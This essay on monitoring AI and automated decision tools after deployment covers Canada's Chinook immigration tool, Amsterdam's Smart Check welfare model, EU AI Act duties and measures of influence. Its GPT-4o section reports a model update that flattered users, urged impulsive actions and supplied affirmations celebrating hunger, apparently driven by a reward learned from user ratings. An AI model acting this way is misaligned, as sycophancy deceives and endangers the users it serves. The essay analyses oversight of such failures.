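Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) decides applications to visit, study and work in Canada. Its case management system spreads each application over many screens, which load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. According to IRCC's *Processing aids* page, department staff built Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool, to put the information on one screen, and first deployed it in March 2018. Tao (2025) writes in *Fair Process* that it expanded to all offices in July 2019. Tao is an immigration lawyer and a critic of the department, but the Federal Court has admitted his evidence on Chinook as expert evidence.

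IRCC measured Chinook's benefit in speed, and a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%. The department did not have to complete an impact assessment before launch because Chinook predates the cut-off in Canada's directive. According to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, an official acknowledged under cross-examination that the developers had no oversight from legal experts at first.

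Tao reports that IRCC also says it has not assessed Chinook because the tool only summarises existing information in a friendlier layout. That reason is hard to reconcile with the government's own guide to the directive, which covers summaries of client information that help officers determine eligibility.

IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. That may be true of the spreadsheet itself, but the department also says Chinook displays notes produced by advanced analytics or other automated tools. The department's examples are mild, such as a note that the applicant is a minor. Officers can also enter indicators, which alert colleagues to a trend or a particular concern, and keywords for applications that may need faster processing, such as those for weddings. An officer who sees an indicator of concern might well read the file differently.

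Chinook also helps officers write refusals by letting them choose and edit standard grounds from a template, then sends the result to the main system. Officers must give reasons for a refusal, so ready-made reasons could make refusing easier relative to approving. No published figures show whether they do. IRCC doesn't keep overall statistics on indicators and keywords, so it can't readily check whether officers refuse flagged applicants more often than similar applicants without a flag.

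### How Chinook came to light

Lawyers learned about Chinook, a tool used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), from a lawsuit. Abigail Ocran, who lived in Ghana, challenged IRCC's refusal to let her study in Canada, arguing that its reasons were contradictory and read as if no human had written them. An IRCC director then described the tool in an affidavit. Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* reports that Chinook reduced pages of documents to a few lines and that officers no longer based their decisions on complete reviews. The Federal Court dismissed Ocran's case in February 2022, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing note for Parliament that the department later reissued with changes.

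IRCC denies that Chinook makes reviews less thorough. In the October 2023 version of its note, IRCC wrote that officers "continue to review all client-submitted information", but it dropped the word "all" in the February 2024 version. The change may be only editorial, but the main factual dispute is whether officers read everything, and logs of which documents they opened would help settle it.

Critics also pointed to a rise in refusals. *Chinook and Canadian immigration*, from the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, puts the refusal rate for study permits at 34% in 2018 and 53% in 2020. This before-and-after comparison does not show that Chinook caused the rise. The pandemic began in 2020, and the mix of applicants may have changed. IRCC was also processing over two million temporary residence applications a year by then, about twice as many as in 2011. A witness whose testimony appears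 on openparliament.ca listed Chinook as one of several theories about falling approvals.

Because IRCC introduced Chinook gradually, it could have compared the change in refusals at the offices that piloted the tool in 2018 with the change at offices that received it in 2019, before the pandemic. That comparison would still have depended on how IRCC chose the pilot offices, but it would have been far more informative than the national refusal rate.

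### What the courts could decide

Applicants have since brought more challenges, but most have not persuaded judges that Chinook itself was the problem. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court held that the use of AI doesn't determine whether a decision is reasonable. IRCC takes the ruling to mean that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) interprets the ruling more narrowly, as requiring applicants to connect the tool to a specific error rather than object to it in general. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had led the officer to omit a key consideration.

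Other applicants won, but on ordinary legal grounds. In *Safarian* (2023) the officer's reasons were illogical, and in *Khosravi* (2023) the officer didn't properly address the applicant's study plan. The judge in *Khosravi* accepted that a tool which gives an officer a truncated view of an application could lead to an unreasonable decision, but he did not find that this had necessarily happened.

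In *Mehrara* (2024), the court again overturned a refusal because the reasons didn't answer the applicants' evidence, and again found no sufficient link to Chinook. But IRCC deletes Chinook's spreadsheets daily, along with the officers' working notes. It describes this as a privacy measure that avoids creating a second database of personal information. By the time applicants have to show how the tool affected a decision, IRCC has already deleted some of the material that might show it. *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making* (Otchengco, 2025) quotes the judge's warning that systemic deletion "may not reflect best practice", and his remark that the outcome might differ in cases with risk indicators.

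Even with complete records, a court would be poorly suited to measuring Chinook's influence on decisions, because a judge reviews one refusal at a time and asks whether its reasons are adequate. If Chinook raised the refusal rate from 34% to 37%, most of the refused applicants would have been refused anyway, and the reasons for the rest could still look adequate.

### The missing impact assessment

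In its 2022 report *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions*, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration recommended a mandatory independent assessment of Chinook and other electronic tools, with oversight by IT security experts. It also asked the government to study Britain and the Netherlands, which had suspended algorithmic systems because of discriminatory bias.

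IRCC then promised an impact assessment of its own and an analysis of effects on different groups, both due in autumn 2023. By December 2023 it had published seven impact assessments, all at Level II, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), but none was for Chinook. In June 2026, three and a half years after the committee's report, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* page still listed the Chinook assessment as "In progress".

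Tao found in internal documents that IRCC had expressed some concern about initial data suggesting a discrepancy in outcomes. The documents also showed that the Treasury Board, which administers the directive, had told the department that Chinook's risk flags might count as automated decision-making. The concern about outcomes is a good reason to publish the data, but it isn't evidence of discrimination, because Tao doesn't specify which outcomes differed, by how much or for whom.

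IRCC has become more open about its tools. It now describes Chinook on its website, and in July 2025 it began attaching the officer's decision notes to refusal letters as a pilot. This should help applicants understand a refusal, though Tao points out that they can't tell from the notes whether the officer used Chinook.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its tool, Smart Check, much more thoroughly. The tool scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed worth investigating. A flag didn't mean rejection, but an investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports obtained the code through a records request and spent eight months testing the model.

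The city chose a type of model that shows how each factor contributes to the score. The model used 15 factors, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background, and flagged any application scoring above 0.56. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of data protection and human rights, instructions and training against automation bias, and checks by several employees before any decision. The city expected the model to pick cases better than staff did and to treat almost all groups more equally.

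It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had to decide what would count as fair, and its original model gave different answers depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
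| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but when groups differ in how often cases need investigating, improving one measure generally makes another worse.

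By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant was Western and for less if the applicant was non-Western, and the reverse applied to cases that had not deserved it. On the earlier applications, the gap almost disappeared. But the city did not try to correct other biases, and the change made the model less fair to full-time parents.

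### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications, and this time its flags led to real investigations. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Dutch Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.

The bias returned in a different form. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city's main aim had been fewer investigations that found more problems, but investigations increased and were barely more likely to find anything than under the old process. The city saw this in its own results and announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

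There were probably too many investigations because the training data differed from real applications. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model makes 350 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so 70% of its flags are right. If only 7% deserve it, the same model makes 49 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, so only 15% are right. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this part of the problem by raising the cut-off score.

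The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021, or the correction may have fitted the old data too closely. The city also admitted that its labels for past cases involved subjective judgement, so the model may have partly learned the habits of particular investigators.

It is also unclear whether the model was worse than the staff it replaced. Caseworkers, too, had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The model replaced their screening completely during the pilot, so the city had no cases that staff alone had screened in the same months, which a hold-out would have provided. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it had to rely on totals that the city calculated. The city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

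Amsterdam's process partly worked. Officials had decided in advance what to measure, looked at the live results and stopped the pilot within months, but by then some applicants had faced needless investigations. The public record is incomplete. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the benefits the city expected before the pilot.

### The GPT-4o update

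On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The approval was the company's own launch review, not a legal risk tier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that review. Staff ran the model through standard sets of test questions, experienced testers talked to it at length, and safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

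OpenAI's update did well on the test questions, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to please users even when doing so is dishonest or against their interests. The company approved the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague doubts.

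Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawal was fast because OpenAI had kept the old version and could switch everyone back to it. An agency that has wrongly refused claims can't undo its mistakes as easily.

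OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this reward probably encouraged agreement and weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI thought several changes might have contributed, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

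The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward, because it mainly measured whether users were pleased, and a user may well be pleased to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant. A benefits office could make the same mistake if it gave half its officers a new summariser and asked which half found their work easier. A summariser that made every claim look simple would do very well on that test.

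OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It made these commitments a week after the failure, so they don't show how it handled later launches.

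The extent of the harm is also hard to estimate. In its first statement, a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the software developer Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin". OpenAI was much more candid in the second, but in neither did it estimate how many people had acted on the model's bad advice. The most striking exchanges were the ones that spread online, and some came from users deliberately testing the model.

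### Three causes of missed effects

Chinook was not assessed because it was too old for the directive to cover and the department regarded it as a display tool. A better questionnaire would have made no difference, because nobody had to fill one in. The benefits summariser could have the same problem in the EU if its provider relied on an exemption.

Amsterdam had made wrongful flags a criterion and measured them carefully, but the old cases it tested on poorly represented the applications that arrived in 2023. A summariser's provider might similarly test it on short, tidy sample files, while a real claimant's file contains eleven years of scanned letters that contradict one another. More testing on the same samples would make the provider more confident but would not show how well the summariser handles real files.

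OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on real users, but nobody had made sycophancy a criterion. OpenAI would probably have seen the problem if it had scored the users' conversations for it. Leaving an effect out of the criteria may also be the most likely failure for summarisers in offices that monitor only performance.

The causes can overlap. Nobody made refusals a criterion for Chinook either, so a rule that covered the tool but required checks only on speed and privacy would have missed the same effect. Amsterdam measured errors for men and women but corrected only the bias linked to nationality. Identifying the main cause still helps because the remedies differ. For example, extending a rule to more systems doesn't make test data more representative, and a live trial can't reveal an effect that nobody measures.

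### What case reports cannot show

Three failures can't show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many approvals to compare them with. Tao counted 26 published impact assessments by Canadian federal bodies as of June 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Many of those approvals may have been sound, and others may have missed effects that nobody has looked for.

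The way these cases became public also makes them unrepresentative. Chinook became known because a refused applicant sued, Smart Check because a city answered a records request unusually fully, and the GPT-4o problem because many users could see it themselves. Journalists and lawyers have little reason to write about a tool that works, so failed approvals are overrepresented in published cases. But a claimant who receives a plausible refusal letter from a small benefits office may never learn that software summarised his file, so published cases also omit failures of this kind. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. To estimate how often approvals miss an effect, researchers would have to sample approved systems without regard to complaints and measure the influence of each one.

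## What the rules require after deployment

Laws on AI require someone to monitor at least some systems after deployment, but they differ on which systems and on what should happen after a bad result. In the EU, most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a tool that qualifies for an exemption is subject to almost none of them. Canada requires federal departments to monitor outcomes whatever a system's impact level. None of the rules expressly requires anyone to compare decisions made with and without an AI output, although several allow for it.

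### What EU deployers and providers must watch

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act.

Article 26 covers deployers. An office that uses a high-risk system has to monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", pass relevant information to the provider, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend its use of the system and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

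The provider writes the instructions, so it largely decides what the office looks for. Suppose the benefits summariser were high-risk and its instructions told the office to check 50 summaries a month against the files. The office could do this and never notice a rise in refusals. If a claimant's appeal takes nine months, logs kept for only six may be gone before it ends, though other laws may require the office to keep them longer.

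Under Article 27, a public office must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The office must update the assessment if it considers that anything in the assessment has changed, such as the groups of people affected, but the Act sets no date for checking.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider follows a written plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The summariser's purpose is to condense documents, so its provider could report excellent performance even if officers refused more claims.

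One could read Article 72 more broadly. The data must also show whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements, which include human oversight and checks for bias, so a conscientious provider could ask how often officers open the original file. But the provider would need the office's records to learn what happened to claimants, and Article 72 mentions data from deployers only as something they "may" provide.

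### What happens when someone finds a problem

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

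Incident reporting works best for events that somebody can recognise. If a summariser's wording led officers to refuse more women than men with similar claims, it might contribute to unlawful discrimination, which would count as a serious incident. But no single refusal would reveal the pattern, so a provider that never compares many decisions is unlikely to find anything to report. The duty to suspend a risky system could also discourage offices from looking for such patterns, especially if they have already reassigned the staff who used to read the files.

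An authority can also act without an incident report. Under Article 79, if it has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act and can order corrections or a withdrawal. Article 82 lets the authority demand further measures when a high-risk system complies with every rule but is still dangerous. An accurate, well-documented summariser that harms claimants could fall under Article 82, but only if it is high-risk.

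Under Article 80, the authority must evaluate an exempt system's classification if it has sufficient reason to consider the system high-risk. If the exemption was wrong, the provider must bring the system into line with the high-risk rules by a deadline the authority sets. The authority can fine a provider that misses the deadline or that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. If the same company built both the summariser and the general-purpose model behind it, the EU's AI Office will usually do this work instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this stronger central enforcement among the main changes.

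The Commission reviews the high-risk list once a year under Article 112. It published its first review on 22 May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change the list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The review covers kinds of use, so it can't establish whether a particular summariser deserves its exemption. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider harm that has already occurred, as shown, for example, by reports to authorities. It will have fewer such reports about exempt systems, because their providers don't have to file any.

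### When the EU duties start

Sources give different starting dates for provider monitoring and incident reports. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 for incident reports, but it predates the amendments. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that provisions the amendments did not postpone still apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says the obligations for high-risk systems as a whole were postponed to December 2027 or August 2028.

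The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they formally began to apply on that date. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply.

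Article 111 leaves little doubt that a provider with a hiring tool on sale today has no duty under Articles 72 and 73 yet. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly after that date, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. In practice, the starting date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027.

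| Duty | Formal start | Practical start for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by deployers (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring by providers (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration of exempt systems (Article 49) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Reclassification by authorities (Article 80) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
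| Yearly review of the list (Article 112) | Yearly after the Act's entry into force in August 2024 | First review published in May 2026 |

For AI in products that need an outside safety check, the postponed rules start on 2 August 2028.

Some systems will have much longer to comply. A private company's hiring tool that goes on sale before December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), which contains the adopted wording, explains that new units of the same model can share this grace period. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A high-risk summariser that a benefits office bought in 2026 could therefore run for about four years before either the office or the provider had to monitor it under the Act. Chinook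 went without an impact assessment in Canada for a similar reason.

The amendments also removed the mandatory common template for monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to adopt binding rules by 2 February 2026, with a template for the provider's monitoring plan and a list of what the plan had to include. Lawmakers replaced these rules with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, which will include a voluntary template. According to the Council of the European Union's text, one reason was to give providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable for a small firm, but it will make plans harder to compare, because providers might track different things, such as decisions or spelling mistakes.

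Enforcement may also start slowly. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed some of the authorities they need, and that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports.

### How an exemption removes the monitoring

Once a provider decides that its system qualifies for an exemption, the system is no longer regulated as high-risk, and most of the later duties no longer apply.

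| Duty or right | High-risk system | Exempt system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider documents the classification or the system | Yes | Yes |
| Provider registers the system | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Public office registers its use | Yes | No |
| Office monitors use and keeps logs | Yes | No |
| Provider follows a monitoring plan | Yes | No |
| Provider reports serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Office tells people it uses the system on their cases | Yes | No |
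| Affected person can ask what role the system played | Yes | No |
| Anyone can complain about a suspected breach | Yes | Yes |

The best way to test whether a summary influences officers' decisions as little as its exemption assumes would be to collect data on those decisions once officers use it. But the Act does not require the provider or the office to collect that data, because the provider has already concluded that the system is exempt. A wrong assumption can therefore go unnoticed for years.

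An office can still monitor an exempt tool voluntarily, so the circularity isn't complete. The amendments make one part of this easier through a new Article 4a, which gives providers and deployers of any AI system a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The office could use such data to check whether disabled claimants from one ethnic group receive harsher summaries. But Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in exempt systems, so the office can choose not to check.

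If the summariser were classified as high-risk, the office would have logs and a duty to monitor the tool, and claimants would know about it, but nobody would have to estimate how it changed decisions. Still, someone investigating a rise in refusals would have a much better chance of explaining it with six months of logs than with none.

### Can the other safeguards replace monitoring?

The provider has to document why its system is exempt and show that document to an authority on request. This discourages careless exemptions and gives an investigator somewhere to start. But the provider writes the document before anyone has used the system, so it can only describe what the system is for and how people should use it. The Act sets no date for revisiting the document.

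Registration has become less informative. An exempt system's entry in the EU database still has to include the provider's details, the system's name and intended purpose, the exemption it relies on and whether it is still on the market. The amendments deleted the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. Public offices don't have to register their use of exempt systems. Someone searching the database could therefore learn that a summariser exists and that its provider considers it preparatory, but not the provider's reasons or whether the local benefits office uses it.

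The entry is even less informative for systems used in policing, migration and asylum. It goes in a section that the public can't see, and the provider doesn't have to say there which exemption it chose. A refused asylum seeker could not use the database to find out that software had summarised her interview.

In its text, the Council of the European Union defends the shorter entry as cheaper and more proportionate, and points out that authorities can still request the provider's full assessment. This defence is reasonable for authorities but weaker for journalists, lawyers and researchers, who cannot request the assessment and who uncovered much of what the public knows about Chinook and Amsterdam's Smart Check.

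Reclassification under Article 80 is the strongest safeguard because it has real consequences. An authority can also use the database for routine checks, for example by selecting twenty exempt summarisers at random and requesting their documents. But it needs sufficient reason to think an exemption is wrong before it can open a formal evaluation, and it may not find one in the documents. Even good evidence of influence might not be enough, because the authority applies the Commission's guidelines, and the current draft doesn't require a separate assessment of a preparatory tool's risk. An authority could argue that a summary which raises refusals from 30% to 33% is more than preparatory, but the provider could reply that the tool's purpose never changed.

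Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the authority. But a claimant must first know about the tool, and Article 26 doesn't require the office to tell him about an exempt one. He must also suspect a breach of the Act, while his grievance is probably that the office refused his claim. Complaints are more likely to come from staff who notice that the summaries keep omitting medical letters.

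The amendments did strengthen one other check by removing a limit from Article 77. Equality bodies and similar authorities could previously request documents under the Act only about high-risk systems. An equality body could now ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's reasons for an exemption if it needs them for its work. Its power to have a system tested still covers only high-risk systems.

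Other laws fill part of the gap. EU data protection law would probably require the benefits office to assess the risks of processing so much health data and to review the assessment if those risks changed. The claimant could also request a copy of his personal data, which should normally include the summary. If he received Summary B, he could point out its omissions in an appeal, and the tribunal might well correct the decision. But like the courts in the Chinook cases, the tribunal would see only one refusal and could not tell whether the summaries had changed the refusal rate.

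Together, these safeguards deal reasonably well with a wrong exemption once someone has evidence of it, but they do little to produce that evidence, because only someone monitoring voluntarily or an unusually determined authority is likely to compare decisions across many cases.

### Canada's scheduled reviews

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids much of this circularity by giving departments two continuing duties for every system in its scope. Section 6.1.3 requires the department to review and update its impact assessment on a schedule, including when the system's functionality or scope changes. Section 6.3.2 requires it to develop ways to monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintentional outcomes and check compliance with the law.

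Neither duty depends on the impact level. If a Canadian department scored the benefits summariser at Level I, it would still have to monitor outcomes. This is an advantage over the EU approach, because departments must still collect the data that could show a low initial score was wrong.

The directive doesn't set the interval between reviews. A sensible department would review more often when refusals are serious and hard to reverse, since a disabled man who loses his rent money in March gains little from a review in December. It would also shorten the interval if the model is updated frequently, if there are changes in who applies or in the guidance that officers follow, or if there is uncertainty, for example because the department answered "unknown" to several questions in its assessment. A stable tool that supports minor permit decisions could probably wait a year or more.

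Monitoring outcomes is also broader than measuring influence, and it is easier to do badly. For example, a department could count refusals every month without learning how the summaries influenced them.

A finding might not change the impact level, since the questionnaire mostly scores things other than influence. The department would have to act on the finding regardless of the score, for instance by changing the summary format.

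### Government AI in the United States and Australia

Under the White House budget office's memo M-25-21, agencies must monitor high-impact AI systems after deployment. Where feasible, they must test these systems and have people review them periodically for harm to performance and security, including problems that may violate privacy or civil rights. Monitoring should be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context of use. An agency that cannot meet the memo's minimum practices must stop using the system unless it has a waiver or an extension.

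Including the context of use is sensible because it could cover officers who gradually stop opening files. The memo lets agencies decide the timing, whereas its 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, required a human review at least once a year. The larger weakness is the "principal basis" threshold, which a summary may not meet even if it changes the outcome of close cases. If an agency decides that its summariser doesn't meet the threshold, these practices don't require it to check whether that decision was right. The agency must still list most of its AI uses in a yearly inventory, where outsiders can at least see that the tool exists.

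The second version of Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025, with its new requirements phased in afterwards. Its threshold suits summaries better, because a use of AI can come within scope if it may materially influence administrative decisions, even without proof that it does. The agency then has to assess the use's impact and name a person accountable for it. But the agency still has to judge for itself whether a summary might influence a decision, and an agency that trusts its officers to read every file could conclude that it wouldn't.

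### The code for general-purpose models

A summariser usually runs on a general-purpose model that another company built. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for providers of the most capable ones. Providers that sign this chapter agree to keep assessing severe, large-scale risks after release and to report serious incidents. The Commission published a template for those reports in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

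These commitments suit dangers such as help with building weapons. A three-point rise in refusals at one benefits office is far too small and local to be noticed under them, so specialists could monitor the underlying model closely without anyone checking its summaries.

### Reviews triggered by dates, changes and harm

A review can start on a set date, after someone changes the system, or when there is evidence of harm, and each kind of trigger misses different effects.

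| What starts the review | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Slow changes in how people use a system, and effects present from the start | Effects that begin and end between reviews |
| A change to the system | Sudden effects of a new model or summary format | Effects present from the start, and changes in staff, workload or claimants |
| Evidence of harm | Severe or visible effects that lead someone to complain | Small effects spread over many people |

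Suppose the benefits office reviews its summariser every January, and on 1 February the provider switches to a new model that lists missed appointments first. Refusals rise by three percentage points, or 30 a month, so there are 330 extra refusals by the next review. A review triggered by the change could have caught the problem in the first weeks, if the provider had announced the update and the office had looked at decisions.

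If a growing backlog leads officers to open fewer files while the model stays the same, a rule that requires a review only when the system changes would not trigger one. A yearly review could reveal the drop by comparing this January with last January. The rule would also not trigger a review after a change in applicants, which may be part of what went wrong in Amsterdam's live pilot.

Reviews triggered by harm take the least work, because nobody has to do anything until a problem appears. They are good at catching failures like the one OpenAI's users noticed within days of the GPT-4o update, but are likely to miss a change in emphasis that affects 30 claimants out of 1,000. The EU relies mostly on this trigger for exempt systems.

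The rules also need to define which changes count. The AI Act and the Canadian directive both try to exclude trivial ones, which is sensible, since moving a button shouldn't require a new assessment. But a provider may not know in advance which updates are trivial. A small edit to the summariser's standing instructions, such as "begin with recent events", could move the missed appointments to the top without affecting accuracy or the intended purpose.

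A combination of triggers therefore works better than any single one. For exempt summarisers, a review on a set date would add the most, because it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem first. The review would have to examine decisions as well as documents, because an office that only reread the provider's description each year would reach the same conclusion every time.

### The case for lighter duties

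EU lawmakers had serious reasons for reducing the compliance burden. According to the Council of the European Union's text, missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more costly than expected. The text also notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized. A five-person firm with a useful summarisation tool might spend months on documents that no authority ever reads, while a large competitor could give the same work to its legal department.

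Privacy is another good reason for restraint. To find out whether summaries affect disabled claimants differently, an office has to keep records that link disability, summaries and decisions. Those records could leak, or a manager could use them to rank officers by how often they refuse claims. Canada's immigration department gives privacy as its reason for deleting Chinook's spreadsheets daily.

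These are better arguments against the full high-risk regime than against any monitoring. For an exempt system, the office that uses it could have a much smaller duty. For example, a public office that uses summaries in decisions about people could keep each summary with the claim, record the model version and the outcome, and review the results once a year. It already keeps the claim and the outcome. The provider would only need to announce updates and supply version numbers, which even a firm with five employees can do.

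An office can monitor outcomes, but privacy affects how it should do so. Monthly totals reveal little about any individual when the groups are large. Where an office needs sensitive data, Article 4a already requires it to restrict access and to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deleting everything immediately would protect claimants' privacy but also prevent them from challenging a summary, because it would no longer exist.

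The lighter approach is right for many exempt tools. Requiring yearly reviews of software that converts scanned forms into text would waste money, because such software gives officers little reason to decide differently. Summaries are a harder case because the experiments show that the selection and order of information can change people's judgements, and an officer may read nothing else. A small duty to check summaries would cost an office with 1,000 claims a month very little compared with the decisions at stake. It would be harder to justify for an office that decides twenty claims a year, which could learn almost nothing from so few.

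## How to measure influence in routine operation

An office that uses AI summaries can measure their influence by deciding a random share of claims without them and comparing the refusal rates. The comparison is simple, but it needs thousands of claims. Most indicators that are easier to collect would not reveal a framing effect.

### What the usual indicators miss

*Accuracy and drift* are the standard subjects of performance monitoring. Drift means a change in the data that a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations use statistical tests to check first whether their data have changed, then whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, and finally which groups of patients the fall affects.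 Even this would improve on current practice. In a review that the paper cites, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

In a benefits office, such tests could catch a sudden rise in claims involving an illness that the summariser handles badly. They would probably miss an update that makes the summaries open with missed appointments, because the claimants haven't changed and every statement is still true. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to models that make predictions, excluding those that write text.

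The *override rate* is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people reverse. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), researchers who study organisations treat it as a core sign of whether people trust a system appropriately, but they have not agreed on how to measure reliance. The rate is also hard to interpret. For example, doctors override about 90% of the alerts in clinical software, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%. That could mean doctors ignore useful warnings or the software produces too many useless ones.

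Officers can't override a summary, because it contains no recommendation. The closest substitute for an override rate is how often officers correct summaries, but Summary B contains no false statement to correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

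*Complaints* arrive late and from an unrepresentative group. The same paper notes that people may not complain because they don't know the procedure or fear that it will count against them. Complaint numbers also mean little without the total number of cases. Twelve complaints would be alarming for 300 summaries but might not be for 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes the same problem for AI incident reports generally.

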